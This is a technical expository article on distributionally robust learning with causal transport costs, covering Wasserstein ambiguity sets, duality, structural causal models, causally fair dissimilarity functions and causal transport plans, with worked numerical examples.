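# Causal transport costs in distributionally robust learning: how causal structure changes the ambiguity set and the worst case

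## Distributionally robust learning and causal models

Distributionally robust learning trains models to keep working when new data differ from the training data. Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on a sample. But the sample is finite, and it often comes from a different population than the one on which the model is later used. Distributionally robust learning therefore considers a set of distributions around the data and picks the parameters with the lowest worst-case average loss over that set. It belongs to a wider field, distributionally robust optimisation, which applies the same approach to stock orders, portfolios and other decisions. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

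Causal models come from a separate literature. They describe which variables cause which others, and therefore how a change in one variable affects the rest. Researchers combine them with distributionally robust learning because a set of "all distributions near the data" contains many that no plausible change in the world would produce, and a causal model offers one way to identify them.

### The min-max problem

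Write $z$ for a data point, $\theta$ for the parameters of the model and $\ell(z,\theta)$ for the loss on $z$. The nominal distribution $P$ is the distribution at the centre of the analysis. It is usually the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/N$ on each of $N$ observations. The learner solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\delta(P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Z,\theta)\big].$$

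Here $\mathcal{B}_\delta(P)$ is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions on which the model must do well, and the radius $\delta$ fixes its size. The supremum, called the worst-case loss, is the largest value that the expected loss reaches or approaches over this set. For the transport distances below, the ambiguity set at $\delta=0$ contains only $P$, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. The inner maximisation is often described as an adversary who sees $\theta$ and then picks $Q$ to maximise the expected loss.

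The result of distributionally robust learning depends on the choice of ambiguity set. Early work used the set of all distributions with given moments, such as a known mean and variance, but as Kuhn and colleagues note, very different distributions can share the same moments. Another family uses divergences, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events. *Decision-making with Side Information* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows a limitation of one of these, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample contains only distributions that reweight the observed points. Suppose the learner wants a rule that assigns a decision to every value of a covariate (a variable observed before the decision), and no covariate value occurs twice in the sample. The best decision at each observed value is then the same whatever the weights, and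 the rule is arbitrary at all other values, so this kind of robustness has no effect on the rule at any radius. Transport distances avoid the problem because they let the adversary move data to points outside the sample.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

A transport plan between $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\pi$ of starting points $z$ and destinations $z'$, where the starting points have distribution $P$ and the destinations have distribution $Q$. It specifies how much probability mass moves from each starting point to each destination. The ground cost $c(z,z')$ of moving one unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$ is nonnegative, and it is zero when $z'=z$. An infinite cost forbids the move. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024) assign infinite cost to any change in the label, so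 that only the features can change.

Most often the ground cost is a power of a distance, $c(z,z')=d(z,z')^p$ with $p\ge 1$. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is then the $p$-th root of the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ contains every transport plan between the two distributions.

A nominal distribution has half its mass at 1 and half at 3, and a second distribution has half its mass at 2 and half at 5. If the ground cost is the absolute difference, the transport plan that sends 1 to 2 and 3 to 5 costs $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 2=1.5$. The crossed plan sends 1 to 5 and 3 to 2, and costs $\tfrac12\cdot 4+\tfrac12\cdot 1=2.5$. Every other plan is a mixture of these two, so its cost lies between theirs, and $W_1=1.5$. With squared differences, the uncrossed plan costs $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot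 4=2.5$ and the crossed plan costs 8.5, so $W_2=\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58$.

The plain Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\delta$. Equivalently, $Q$ is in the ball if some plan transports $P$ to $Q$ at a mean ground cost of at most $\delta^p$. The ball is "plain" because it places no other restriction on the plan, which leaves only the ground cost to shape it. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) observes that users often fix the ground cost in advance, for instance as a Euclidean distance, although it largely determines the geometry of the set.

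### The dual formula and the moving of data points

The inner maximisation runs over infinitely many distributions. A duality theorem turns it into a search over a single number:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(\ell(z')-\lambda\, d(Z,z')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The formula omits the parameters $\theta$ because they are fixed here. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for any positive radius, provided the loss is upper semicontinuous (its value never drops at a limit point) and its mean under $P$ is not minus infinity.

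One direction of the duality has a short proof. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and any transport plan with $\mathbb{E}[d(Z,Z')^p]\le\delta^p$, the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z')]$ is at most $\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z')-\lambda d(Z,Z')^p]$. The second term is at most $\mathbb{E}[\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda d(Z,z')^p\}]$, which optimizes the destination separately for each starting point. The harder direction shows that, for the right $\lambda$, the resulting bound equals the supremum of the expected loss over all such plans.

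The supremum is inside the expectation over data points, so once $\lambda$ is fixed, the adversary can treat each point separately. It moves each point to the destination $z'$ that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. The points interact only through their shared $\lambda$, which rises until their combined transport cost fits the budget.

In the earlier example, the nominal distribution is on 1 and 3, the loss is $\ell(z)=z^2$, the ground cost is squared distance and $\delta=0.5$. The nominal loss is $(1+9)/2=5$. For $\lambda>1$, the expression $z'^2-\lambda(z'-z)^2$ is largest at $z'=\tfrac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}z$, where it equals $\tfrac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}z^2$; for $\lambda\le 1$ the supremum is infinite. The dual problem therefore minimises $\lambda\delta^2+5\lambda/(\lambda-1)$ over $\lambda>1$, which gives $\lambda=1+\sqrt5/\delta\approx 5.47$ and a worst-case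 loss of $(\sqrt5+\delta)^2\approx 7.49$. The adversary multiplies both points by about 1.22, moving 1 to 1.22 and 3 to 3.67. The squared moves are 0.05 and 0.45, and their mean is 0.25, which equals the budget $\delta^2$.

Nine tenths of the budget thus goes to the point at 3, where a move raises the loss more. In the usual form of adversarial training, by contrast, every point has its own fixed limit. If each point could move by at most 0.5, the adversary would choose 1.5 and 3.5, for a loss of only 7.25. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) relates the multiplier $\lambda$ to the slope of the worst-case loss. In the example, a small increase in the budget $\delta^2$ raises the worst-case loss by about 5.47 times that increase.

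The adversary may also split a point instead of moving all of it. Let the loss be 1 if $z\ge 4$ and 0 otherwise, with the absolute difference as ground cost and $\delta=0.25$. Moving the whole point at 3 to 4 would cost 0.5, twice the budget, so the adversary moves only half of it, for a worst-case loss of 0.25. At the optimal multiplier, $\lambda=1$, moving that point is exactly as good as leaving it, so the adversary can split it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) constructs worst cases by splitting observations when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave pieces. Each observation divides into at most as many parts as the loss has pieces, and all displacements share the budget. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses a similar reduction to finitely many displacements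 in its algorithm. If the loss is concave, the adversary does not need to split points, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) proves that the problem then coincides exactly with a classical robust one, in which the adversary picks points instead of distributions.

### Structural causal models

So far a data point is a bare list of numbers. Nothing in the plain ball records that some of these numbers may be produced by others. A structural causal model adds this information. It gives each variable $V_i$ an equation

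$$V_i := f_i\big(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\,U_i\big),$$

where $V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of $V_i$, and $U_i$ for its noise, meaning everything else that affects it. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and one may not rearrange the equation and read it backwards as a second causal claim. The graph of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and these arrows never form a loop. The noises are independent of one another, which amounts to assuming that no unobserved factor influences two variables at once. This is a strong assumption in most social data.

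Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, use a model with only two variables, age $A$ and education $E$:

$$A:=U_A,\qquad E:=\alpha A+U_E.$$

Both noise terms are standard normal, so the units are standard deviations, not years. The graph has a single arrow from age to education, and $\alpha$ measures the strength of this effect. We set $\alpha=0.5$, so age and education have a covariance of 0.5 in the population.

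The pair is an additive noise model because the noise enters each equation as a separate term, $V_i:=f_i(V_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})+U_i$. Anyone who knows the equations can therefore recover the noise from the data by subtraction. A person with $A=1$ and $E=1.2$, for example, has $U_A=1$ and $U_E=1.2-0.5=0.7$. Each point in the space of observed variables thus corresponds to exactly one point in the noise space, and vice versa.

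An intervention changes the equations. A hard intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Setting age to 2, usually written $do(A:=2)$, changes the education equation to $E:=0.5\cdot 2+U_E$. A shift intervention adds a constant to an equation and keeps its dependence on the causes, as in $E:=0.5A+U_E+1$. Both kinds act only downstream, so a change in age affects education through the second equation, but a change in education does not affect age.

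A counterfactual applies an intervention to one individual. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) write out the calculation for both kinds of intervention. It has three steps: recover the individual's noise from the observed values, change the equations, and recompute the variables from the same noise. For example, the person at $(1,\,1.2)$ has noise $(1,\,0.7)$. If their age were set to 2, their education would have been $0.5\cdot 2+0.7=1.7$.

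| Intervention | Person at $(A,E)=(1,\,1.2)$ becomes | Covariance of age and education in the population |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(1,\,1.2)$ | 0.5 |
| Hard, $A:=2$ | $(2,\,1.7)$ | 0 |
| Shift of age by 1 | $(2,\,1.7)$ | 0.5 |
| Hard, $E:=2$ | $(1,\,2)$ | 0 |
| Shift of education by 1 | $(1,\,2.2)$ | 0.5 |

Setting age to 2 and shifting age by 1 have the same effect on this person but different effects on the population. The hard intervention sets everyone's age to 2, which removes all variation in age, whereas the shift adds 1 to everyone's age and preserves the shape of the distribution.

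None of this follows from the joint distribution of age and education alone. In the reverse model, education comes first with variance 1.25 and age follows as $A:=0.4E+U'_A$, where $U'_A$ is independent normal noise with variance 0.8. The variances and covariance match those of the original model, and because everything is normal, the joint distribution does too. The two models therefore cannot be distinguished from observational data, however much is available. Yet in the reverse model, setting the person's age to 2 leaves education at 1.2. The direction of the arrow has to come from knowledge outside the data, and a method that relies on it inherits any mistake in it.

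### Why a plain ball can be too broad

In the plain ball, the transport cost counts changes in age and education separately, and the adversary may combine them freely. Consider the loss $(A-E)^2$, one of the test functions of Ehyaei and colleagues (2025), with squared Euclidean distance as ground cost and $\delta=0.5$. The nominal loss is 1.25. Moving age and education by equal amounts in opposite directions widens the gap between them at the lowest transport cost. The method from the one-dimensional example then gives a worst-case loss of $(\sqrt{1.25}+\sqrt{0.5})^2\approx 3.33$. The adversary reaches this loss by adding about $0.32\,(A-E)$ to each person's age and subtracting the same amount from the person's education.

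In the resulting distribution, the covariance of age and education is $-0.02$, so the effect of age on education has essentially disappeared. To produce this distribution, the original equations would need noises with a covariance of $-0.74$, but the causal model requires the noises to be independent. Therefore, no change in the noise distributions that keeps the noises independent could turn the original population into this one. A model trained against this distribution gives up accuracy to guard against a population that cannot arise while the equations hold.

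The breadth of the plain ball is useful if the link between age and education could itself weaken, because a distribution with no such link is then worth guarding against. This could happen if, say, a country opened its universities to older students. If the link is stable and only the make-up of the population varies, the same breadth makes the learned model needlessly cautious. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) have the stable case in mind when they write that the plain ball suits unstructured data but fails for data with temporal or causal structure.

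The difficulty remains even when the radius is small. Yang and colleagues give a geometrical example with a covariate $x$ and an outcome $z$. In the nominal distribution, $x$ has a single value and $z$ is uniform along a vertical line segment, so the covariate carries no information about the outcome. If the segment has length 1 and is tilted about one end by 0.01 radians, its points move by only 0.005 on average, but $x$ now determines $z$ exactly. Every plain Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution, however small, contains tilted segments of this kind. *Optimal transport and Wasserstein distances for causal models* (Cheridito and Eckstein, 2023) reports a related problem with the average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome when an intervention switches a treatment on. This effect is not continuous in the plain Wasserstein distance, so two distributions can be arbitrarily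 close while their treatment effects differ by an amount that does not shrink.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also object that plain balls may contain "highly irrelevant distributions", which are very unlikely to have generated the data but may strongly affect the expected loss. They address this without causal knowledge, by dividing the sample space into regions and giving each its own transport budget. Causal structure is thus one of several sources of restrictions on the ambiguity set. As with any restriction, if the assumed structure is wrong, the smaller set may leave out the true distribution, and the method then no longer provides the protection it promises.

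### Where causal structure can enter

A causal model can change three parts of the ball's definition: the ground cost, the allowed transport plans and the allowed distributions.

Changing the ground cost changes how much of the budget each move uses, but the adversary can still choose any transport plan within the budget. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) use a noise-space cost, which compares two people by their noise values instead of their observed features. Under this cost, the move from $(1,\,1.2)$ to $(2,\,1.7)$ counts as a change in age alone, because the change in education follows from the change in age.

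Restricting transport plans rules out some ways of moving the data, whatever their transport cost. In a causal transport plan, earlier variables may not move in response to later ones. With age first and education second, the adversary's plan for the loss $(A-E)^2$ breaks this rule because it shifts age by different amounts for people of the same age, depending on their education. In a graph-causal plan, each variable's move may depend only on that variable and its direct causes in a given graph.

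One can also restrict the distributions themselves, admitting only those that the original equations generate from independent noises. This excludes the worst case computed above from the ambiguity set, because its noises have a covariance of $-0.74$. Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) impose this condition and also require the transport plans to be structural causal plans, which move each noise variable separately and leave the equations unchanged.

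These constructions are all called "causal", but the meaning of the word varies. For Yang and colleagues it is a restriction on information, which requires the new covariate to be independent of the old outcome given the old covariate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure*, keep this condition and add a term that spreads the worst case over a continuous range. Neither definition contains a structural equation, and both can be imposed on any two variables that have an order, whether or not the earlier one affects the later. Cheridito and Eckstein start from a directed graph, where each missing arrow adds a constraint. If arrows run in both directions between every two variables, no constraint remains and their causal distance is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. In both papers by Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, "causal"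 refers to the structural equations, but the 2024 paper uses them to set transport costs and the 2025 paper uses them to exclude distributions.

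## Measuring transport cost in the noise of a causal model

The most limited way to use structural equations is to define the ground cost with them and leave the rest of the plain ball unchanged. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) did this for a problem in fairness, where the central question is which people a classifier should treat alike.

### Fair distances before causal models

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar outcomes. In a common formal version, the distance between a model's outputs for two people must be at most a constant times the distance between the people. The strength of this requirement depends on how the second distance is defined. Euclidean distance on the features is often a poor choice, because it counts differences that result only from gender or ethnicity.

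*Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) turned this requirement into a distributionally robust learning problem modeled on the correspondence study. In such a study, an investigator changes the names on résumés to names more common in another ethnic group and checks whether a screening system does worse on the edited versions. The adversary takes the investigator's role. An expert specifies a set of sensitive directions in the feature space, or a procedure learns them from data. Moves along these directions have zero transport cost. Other changes to the features have a transport cost equal to their squared length, and a change of label has infinite cost.

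Their training algorithm repeats three steps. For each example in a batch, it finds the features that maximise the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. It raises $\lambda$ if the cost of these moves exceeds the budget and lowers it if the cost is below the budget. Then it updates the model on the moved examples.

Fixed directions are enough if gender has only linear effects, because switching gender then moves everyone along the same line. If the effect of gender on income depends on education, switching gender moves people with different levels of education in different directions, and the analyst needs the causal model's equations.

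### Gender, education and income

Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a model of gender $G$, education $E$ and income $I$:

$$G:=U_G,\qquad E:=G+U_E,\qquad I:=G+2E+U_I.$$

The noise $U_G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, with equal probability. The other two noises are standard normal and represent a person's talent for education and for earning. Gender affects income both directly and through education.

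A man with education 1 and income 1 has noises $U_E=1-1=0$ and $U_I=1-1-2=-2$. Let the ground cost be the sum of the absolute changes in education and income. If his talent for education, $U_E$, rises by 0.05, his education becomes 1.05 and his income 1.10, at a cost of 0.15. If he had instead been a woman with the same noises, education would have been 0 and income $-2$, at a cost of $1+3=4$. If gender, education and income did not affect one another, the change in talent would cost 0.05 and the change of gender would cost nothing.

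The feature distance thus triples the cost of a small difference in talent, because the difference carries through the equations to income. It also places two versions of the same person far apart. The noise-space cost compares $U_E$ and $U_I$ instead. It is 0.05 for the shift in talent and zero for the switch of gender, which leaves both talents unchanged.

### Two conditions on the cost

The cost in the 2024 paper is a "causally fair dissimilarity function", which meets two conditions. First, the cost must be zero between a person and each of their twins, the counterfactual versions that result from setting the sensitive attribute to each of its possible values. Second, the cost must satisfy a form of continuity under shift interventions on the non-sensitive variables. For every person $v$ and every $\eta>0$, there is an $\varepsilon>0$ such that any such shift of size at most $\varepsilon$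 leads to a point at a cost below $\eta$.

Proposition 1 of the paper describes all costs of this kind. Let $g$ replace each non-sensitive variable by its noise and leave the sensitive attributes at their observed values, and let $P_X$ then drop the sensitive attributes. The cost has the form

$$d(v,v')=d_X\big(P_X(g(v)),\,P_X(g(v'))\big),$$

where $d_X$ compares only the noises of non-sensitive variables. For the man in the example, $g$ gives $(1,0,-2)$ and $P_X$ leaves $(0,-2)$. His female twin yields the same pair.

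Any cost of this form meets both conditions if $d_X$ is continuous around pairs of equal points. Conversely, any cost that meets both conditions and the triangle inequality has this form. Moving from $v$ to a twin of $v$ has zero cost, so by the triangle inequality the cost from $v$ to $v'$ is at most the cost from the twin to $v'$. Swapping $v$ and its twin gives the reverse inequality, so the two costs are equal. The cost therefore does not depend on gender at either end.

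The map $g$ keeps the sensitive attributes as observed because their noise may not have a value for every twin. *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2023) gives an example in which the first variable is 1 or $-1$, and the second variable, which is sensitive, equals the first multiplied by a noise of 0 or 1. For the point $(1,1)$, the twin with a second value of $-1$ would need a noise of $-1$, which the model never generates. A distance defined only on the model's noise values therefore does not apply to this twin.

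The two conditions still allow many choices of $d_X$. For example, $|\Delta_E|+|2\Delta_E+\Delta_I|$, where $\Delta_E$ and $\Delta_I$ are the differences in the two talents, is a norm that ignores gender and meets both conditions. It gives 0.15 for the shift in the example, the same as the feature distance. The conditions therefore make the transport cost between twins zero but do not remove the tripling. Removing it also requires choosing a standard norm on the noises, which treats a unit of educational talent as equal to a unit of earning talent. The paper's theorems allow any norm. The calculations below use the Euclidean norm unless otherwise stated, and changing a label still has infinite cost.

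### Duality when some moves are free

Several versions of the duality theorem for the plain ball assume that only identical points have zero cost between them. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, make this their first assumption. A causally fair cost violates it, because a man and his female twin are different points at zero cost. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) therefore prove a theorem of their own. For a loss that is upper semicontinuous and integrable under the nominal distribution, it states

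$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{B}_\delta(P)}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(V)]=\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{a}\,\sup_{\Delta}\big(\ell(\mathrm{CF}(V_a,\Delta))-\lambda\|\Delta\|^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $V_a$ is the twin with sensitive attribute $a$, and $\mathrm{CF}(V_a,\Delta)$ is that twin after its non-sensitive noises are shifted by $\Delta$. The formula omits the label because the label cannot change. The shifts leave the sensitive attribute at $a$ even if it has causes in the model.

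The proof separates changes with zero transport cost from those with positive cost. Changing a person's gender has zero cost, so the adversary can give each person whichever gender produces the larger loss. Taking this larger value defines a new loss that depends only on the talents. Changing the talents has positive cost, so the standard theorem applies to the new loss.

It is debatable how much a new theorem was needed. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) assumes only that a point has zero transport cost to itself, along with measurability conditions. Its proof treats the worst-case loss as a function of the budget. This function is concave, so it can be recovered from its tangent lines, whose slopes are the values of $\lambda$. The argument does not require different points to be a positive distance apart.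 The theorem's stated assumptions therefore allow costs like those in the 2024 paper, although that paper lists it among the theorems that exclude them. The 2024 theorem adds an explicit split into a zero-cost choice of twin and a shift with positive cost. It also fills a gap in the earlier fairness work, since Yurochkin and colleagues took their dual from Blanchet and Murthy even though moves along their sensitive directions had zero cost.

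The free moves do change what the radius means. With free twins, a set of radius zero contains not only the nominal distribution but also every distribution that results from reassigning genders and letting education and income follow. The loss at radius zero is then the counterfactual loss,

$$R^{\mathrm{cf}}=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_a \ell(V_a)\Big],$$

in which each person counts with the worst of their twins.

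### The penalty for linear models

For linear equations and a linear score $\theta^\top v$, the worst-case loss has a closed form. Let $M$ be the matrix that turns gender and the two talents back into the observed variables. In the example,

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row gives the total effects on income, which are 3 for gender (1 directly and 2 through education), 2 for educational talent and 1 for earning talent. The score equals $(M^\top\theta)^\top u$ with $u=g(v)$, so the entries of $M^\top\theta$ are the total effects of gender and the two talents on the score.

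Write $w=P_X(M^\top\theta)$ for the non-sensitive part. A shift $\Delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\Delta$. The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest such change for a shift of length one, so the change is at most $\|w\|_*\|\Delta\|$. Suppose the loss is a function $h$ of the prediction error $y-\theta^\top v$, or of the label times the score, and never changes faster than $L_h$ per unit. With $p=1$, the mean length of the shifts is at most $\delta$, so shifts can add at most $\delta L_h\|w\|_*$ to the counterfactual loss. The adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes if $h$ keeps growing at slope $L_h$ far from the data, by moving a small fraction of the mass a very long way. Hence

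$$R_\delta=R^{\mathrm{cf}}+\delta\,L_h\,\big\|P_X(M^\top\theta)\big\|_*.$$

This covers the absolute error, the Huber loss and the logistic loss. For the $p$-th power of a loss such as the absolute error or the hinge loss, the corresponding result is

$$R_\delta=\Big(\big(R^{\mathrm{cf}}\big)^{1/p}+\delta\,\big\|P_X(M^\top\theta)\big\|_*\Big)^p,$$

where $R^{\mathrm{cf}}$ now averages the $p$-th power. Squared error is the case $p=2$. The adversary then shifts each person in proportion to the size of their error.

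Both formulas assume that the sensitive attribute has a limited range. If its range is unlimited, as for a normally distributed age, the adversary can move people arbitrarily far at zero transport cost. The worst-case loss is then finite only for weights under which the attribute has no total effect on the score. For those weights, the counterfactual loss reduces to the ordinary loss.

With weights $(0,1,1)$ on gender, education and income, $M^\top\theta=(4,3,1)$. The non-sensitive part is $(3,1)$, so the Euclidean penalty factor is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. Without the causal model, the same method treats the three variables as unrelated, uses the weights $(1,1)$ directly and gets $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$. If the ground cost instead adds up absolute changes in the talents, the dual norm is the largest entry, and the factors are 3 with the causal model and 1 without it.

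| Weights on $(G,E,I)$ | Total effects of gender and the two talents | Penalty factor with the causal model | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(1,1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(3,2,1)$ | 2.24 | 1 |
| $(0,1,1)$ | $(4,3,1)$ | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| $(0,-2,1)$ | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 | 2.24 |
| $(-4,1,1)$ | $(0,3,1)$ | 3.16 | 1.41 |

A weight on education alone has a factor of 1 with or without the causal model, even though education has a large effect downstream. That effect matters only when income also carries weight, because a change in educational talent then reaches the score by two routes. A weight on income alone is penalised more heavily under the causal model, because income collects the effects of everything upstream.

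The penalty therefore depends on total effects, so weights can offset one another. In the fourth row, the weight of $-2$ on education cancels the effect of educational talent that comes through income, and the factor falls from 2.24 to 1. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights ranks these two scores in the opposite order.

Gender enters through the counterfactual loss, not the penalty, as the third and last rows show. The weights $(0,1,1)$ ignore the recorded gender, but switching gender still changes the score by 4 through education and income. The weights $(-4,1,1)$ use the recorded gender to cancel these effects, so switching gender leaves the score unchanged. Without the causal model, the first weights would look fair and the second unfair, because changing only the gender entry, at zero transport cost, leaves the first score unchanged and changes the second by 4. On the Adult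 and COMPAS datasets, classifiers trained by this method were fairer than ordinary ones but less accurate.

### A first-order formula for nonlinear models

If the equations or the score are nonlinear, the effect of a shift depends on where a person starts, and no single matrix $M$ describes it. Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) then approximate the worst case for small radii. They assume that the noises have a bounded range, that the equations and the loss are twice continuously differentiable in the non-sensitive variables, and that $p\ge 2$. With $q=p/(p-1)$, their formula is

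$$R_\delta=R^{\mathrm{cf}}+\delta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_a\big\|\nabla_{\mathrm{CF}}\,\ell(V_a)\big\|_*^{\,q}\Big]\Big)^{1/q}+O(\delta^2).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathrm{CF}}$ measures how fast the loss changes when the noises shift and all downstream variables respond. Suppose the income equation were $I:=G+E^2+U_I$ and the loss were income. The gradient with respect to the two talents would be $(2E,1)$. Its length is 1 for a person with education 0 and 4.12 for one with education 2, so most of the adversary's budget would go to the highly educated.

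In general, however, the first-order term is only an upper bound, because the formula maximizes the loss and the gradient over twins separately, and the two maxima may belong to different twins. For example, suppose the population is a single person with talent $u=0$, whose loss is 1 as a woman, whatever her talent, and $u$ as a man. The formula adds $\delta$ times the man's slope to the woman's loss and gives $1+\delta$. But a small shift in talent gains nothing, because the man's loss stays far below 1. With $p=2$, the adversary does best by moving a small part of the mass to $u=2$, which gives a worst-case loss of $1+\delta^2/4$. At $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives 1.1 and the true value is 1.0025. The formula is accurate to first order when, for almost every person, the twin with the largest loss also has the steepest gradient, or when the score does not depend on gender.

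The paper also gives an approximation that needs no gradients when the sensitive attribute has finitely many values. It replaces each of the $N$ observations with $K$ movable copies that share the transport budget, and evaluates each copy at its worst twin. If the loss does not grow too fast with distance, the result falls short of the true worst case by at most a constant divided by $NK$.

### What the arrows contribute

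A noise-space cost needs a full causal model, but in one important case it uses very little of it. Suppose the equations are linear, no attribute is sensitive, and the Euclidean norm measures each noise in units of its own standard deviation. The cost is then the Mahalanobis distance, a classical measure that depends only on the covariance matrix of the features. In the earlier model of age and education, a move by $(\Delta_A,\Delta_E)$ has the squared cost

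$$\Delta_A^2+(\Delta_E-0.5\,\Delta_A)^2=1.25\,\Delta_A^2-\Delta_A\Delta_E+\Delta_E^2.$$

The reverse model, in which education affects age, gives the same expression once its noises are standardised. The two models imply different effects for every intervention on age, but they define the same ambiguity set. This version therefore gives protection that depends on the correlations in the data but not on the direction of the causal arrow.

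The direction starts to matter with other norms, with nonlinear equations and, above all, with a sensitive attribute. If age is sensitive, the two models give the same person different twins, so their free moves and therefore their ambiguity sets differ. Ehyaei and colleagues (2023) argue that learning a causally fair cost from observational or interventional data requires assumptions about the structural equations. They propose to learn it from pairs of people labelled as close or distant. The 2024 paper instead assumes additive noise and bounds the error from estimating the cost.

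Keeping the label fixed is a further assumption about how the world responds. In the synthetic data of the 2024 paper, the probability of a positive label depends on the two non-sensitive features. If someone raised one of these features, some labels would change too, but the adversary raises the feature and keeps the label. This assumption suits a classifier that should ignore small errors in a person's record better than one that should predict the consequences of a policy.

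### Dependent noises in the worst case

As in the plain ball, the adversary can make independent noises dependent, because the way it moves each part of a person's record can depend on the entire record.

Free changes of gender already have this effect. With weights $(0,1,1)$, the score is $4G+3U_E+U_I$. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the score and 2, its mean. The nominal loss is 14, of which 4 comes from gender and 10 from the talents. At radius zero the talents cannot change, but the adversary can choose each person's gender. It assigns male to everyone with positive $3U_E+U_I$ and female to everyone else, so that talents determine gender in the resulting population. This raises the loss to 24.1.

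If gender had to stay independent of the talents, the adversary could change only the share of men, and the loss would be 14 for any share. The whole increase therefore comes from a dependence between gender and talents that the causal model rules out. Allowing this dependence is intentional in individual fairness, where the goal is for each person's prediction to hold up under either gender. But it is far-fetched as a description of how a population might change.

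The talents also become dependent on each other when the radius is positive. For example, the fair weights $(-4,1,1)$ give the score $3U_E+U_I$. With the squared score as loss, $p=2$ and $\delta=1$, the nominal loss is 10, and the formula for squared error gives a worst-case loss of $(\sqrt{10}+\sqrt{10})^2=40$. The adversary reaches this loss by adding 0.3 times each person's score to their educational talent and 0.1 times the score to their earning talent. Because the score includes both talents, these changes raise the correlation between them from 0 to 0.41.

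The later set of Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) excludes this because it requires the noises to remain independent. With the same noise-space cost and radius, the adversary's nearly optimal move is to double everyone's educational talent and stretch earning talent by about 6%. The worst-case loss is 37.1. In this example, the dependence between the talents accounts for about a tenth of the increase over the nominal loss.

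Changing the ground cost would not solve the problem, because a ground cost depends only on one starting point and one destination. It cannot express a condition on how the noises vary together across a population. Such a condition has to apply to the transport plan or to the distribution it produces.

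## Transport plans in which covariates may not respond to outcomes

The simplest condition on a transport plan restricts what each move may depend on. A firm that stocks vending machines knows a machine's location and the weather before it learns how many cans the machine sells. Yang and colleagues build this order into the plan. The adversary may move covariates and outcomes at the same ground cost as in the plain ball, but where it moves a covariate may not depend on the outcome.

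### The definition

Let $(X,Z)$ be the covariate and outcome at the starting point and $(X',Z')$ those at the destination. A transport plan is causal if

$$X' \perp Z \mid X,$$

that is, if the new covariate is independent of the old outcome given the old covariate. The new outcome has no such limit and may depend on $X$, $Z$ and $X'$ together. The causal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan of this kind:

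$$C_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi_c(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|X-X'\|^p+\|Z-Z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\Pi_c(P,Q)$ contains the causal plans from $P$ to $Q$. A plan that does not split points is causal if it has the form $(x,z)\mapsto(T_1(x),\,T_2(x,z))$. In the vending-machine case, $T_1$ changes the location or the weather without regard to sales, and $T_2$ changes sales in any way at all.

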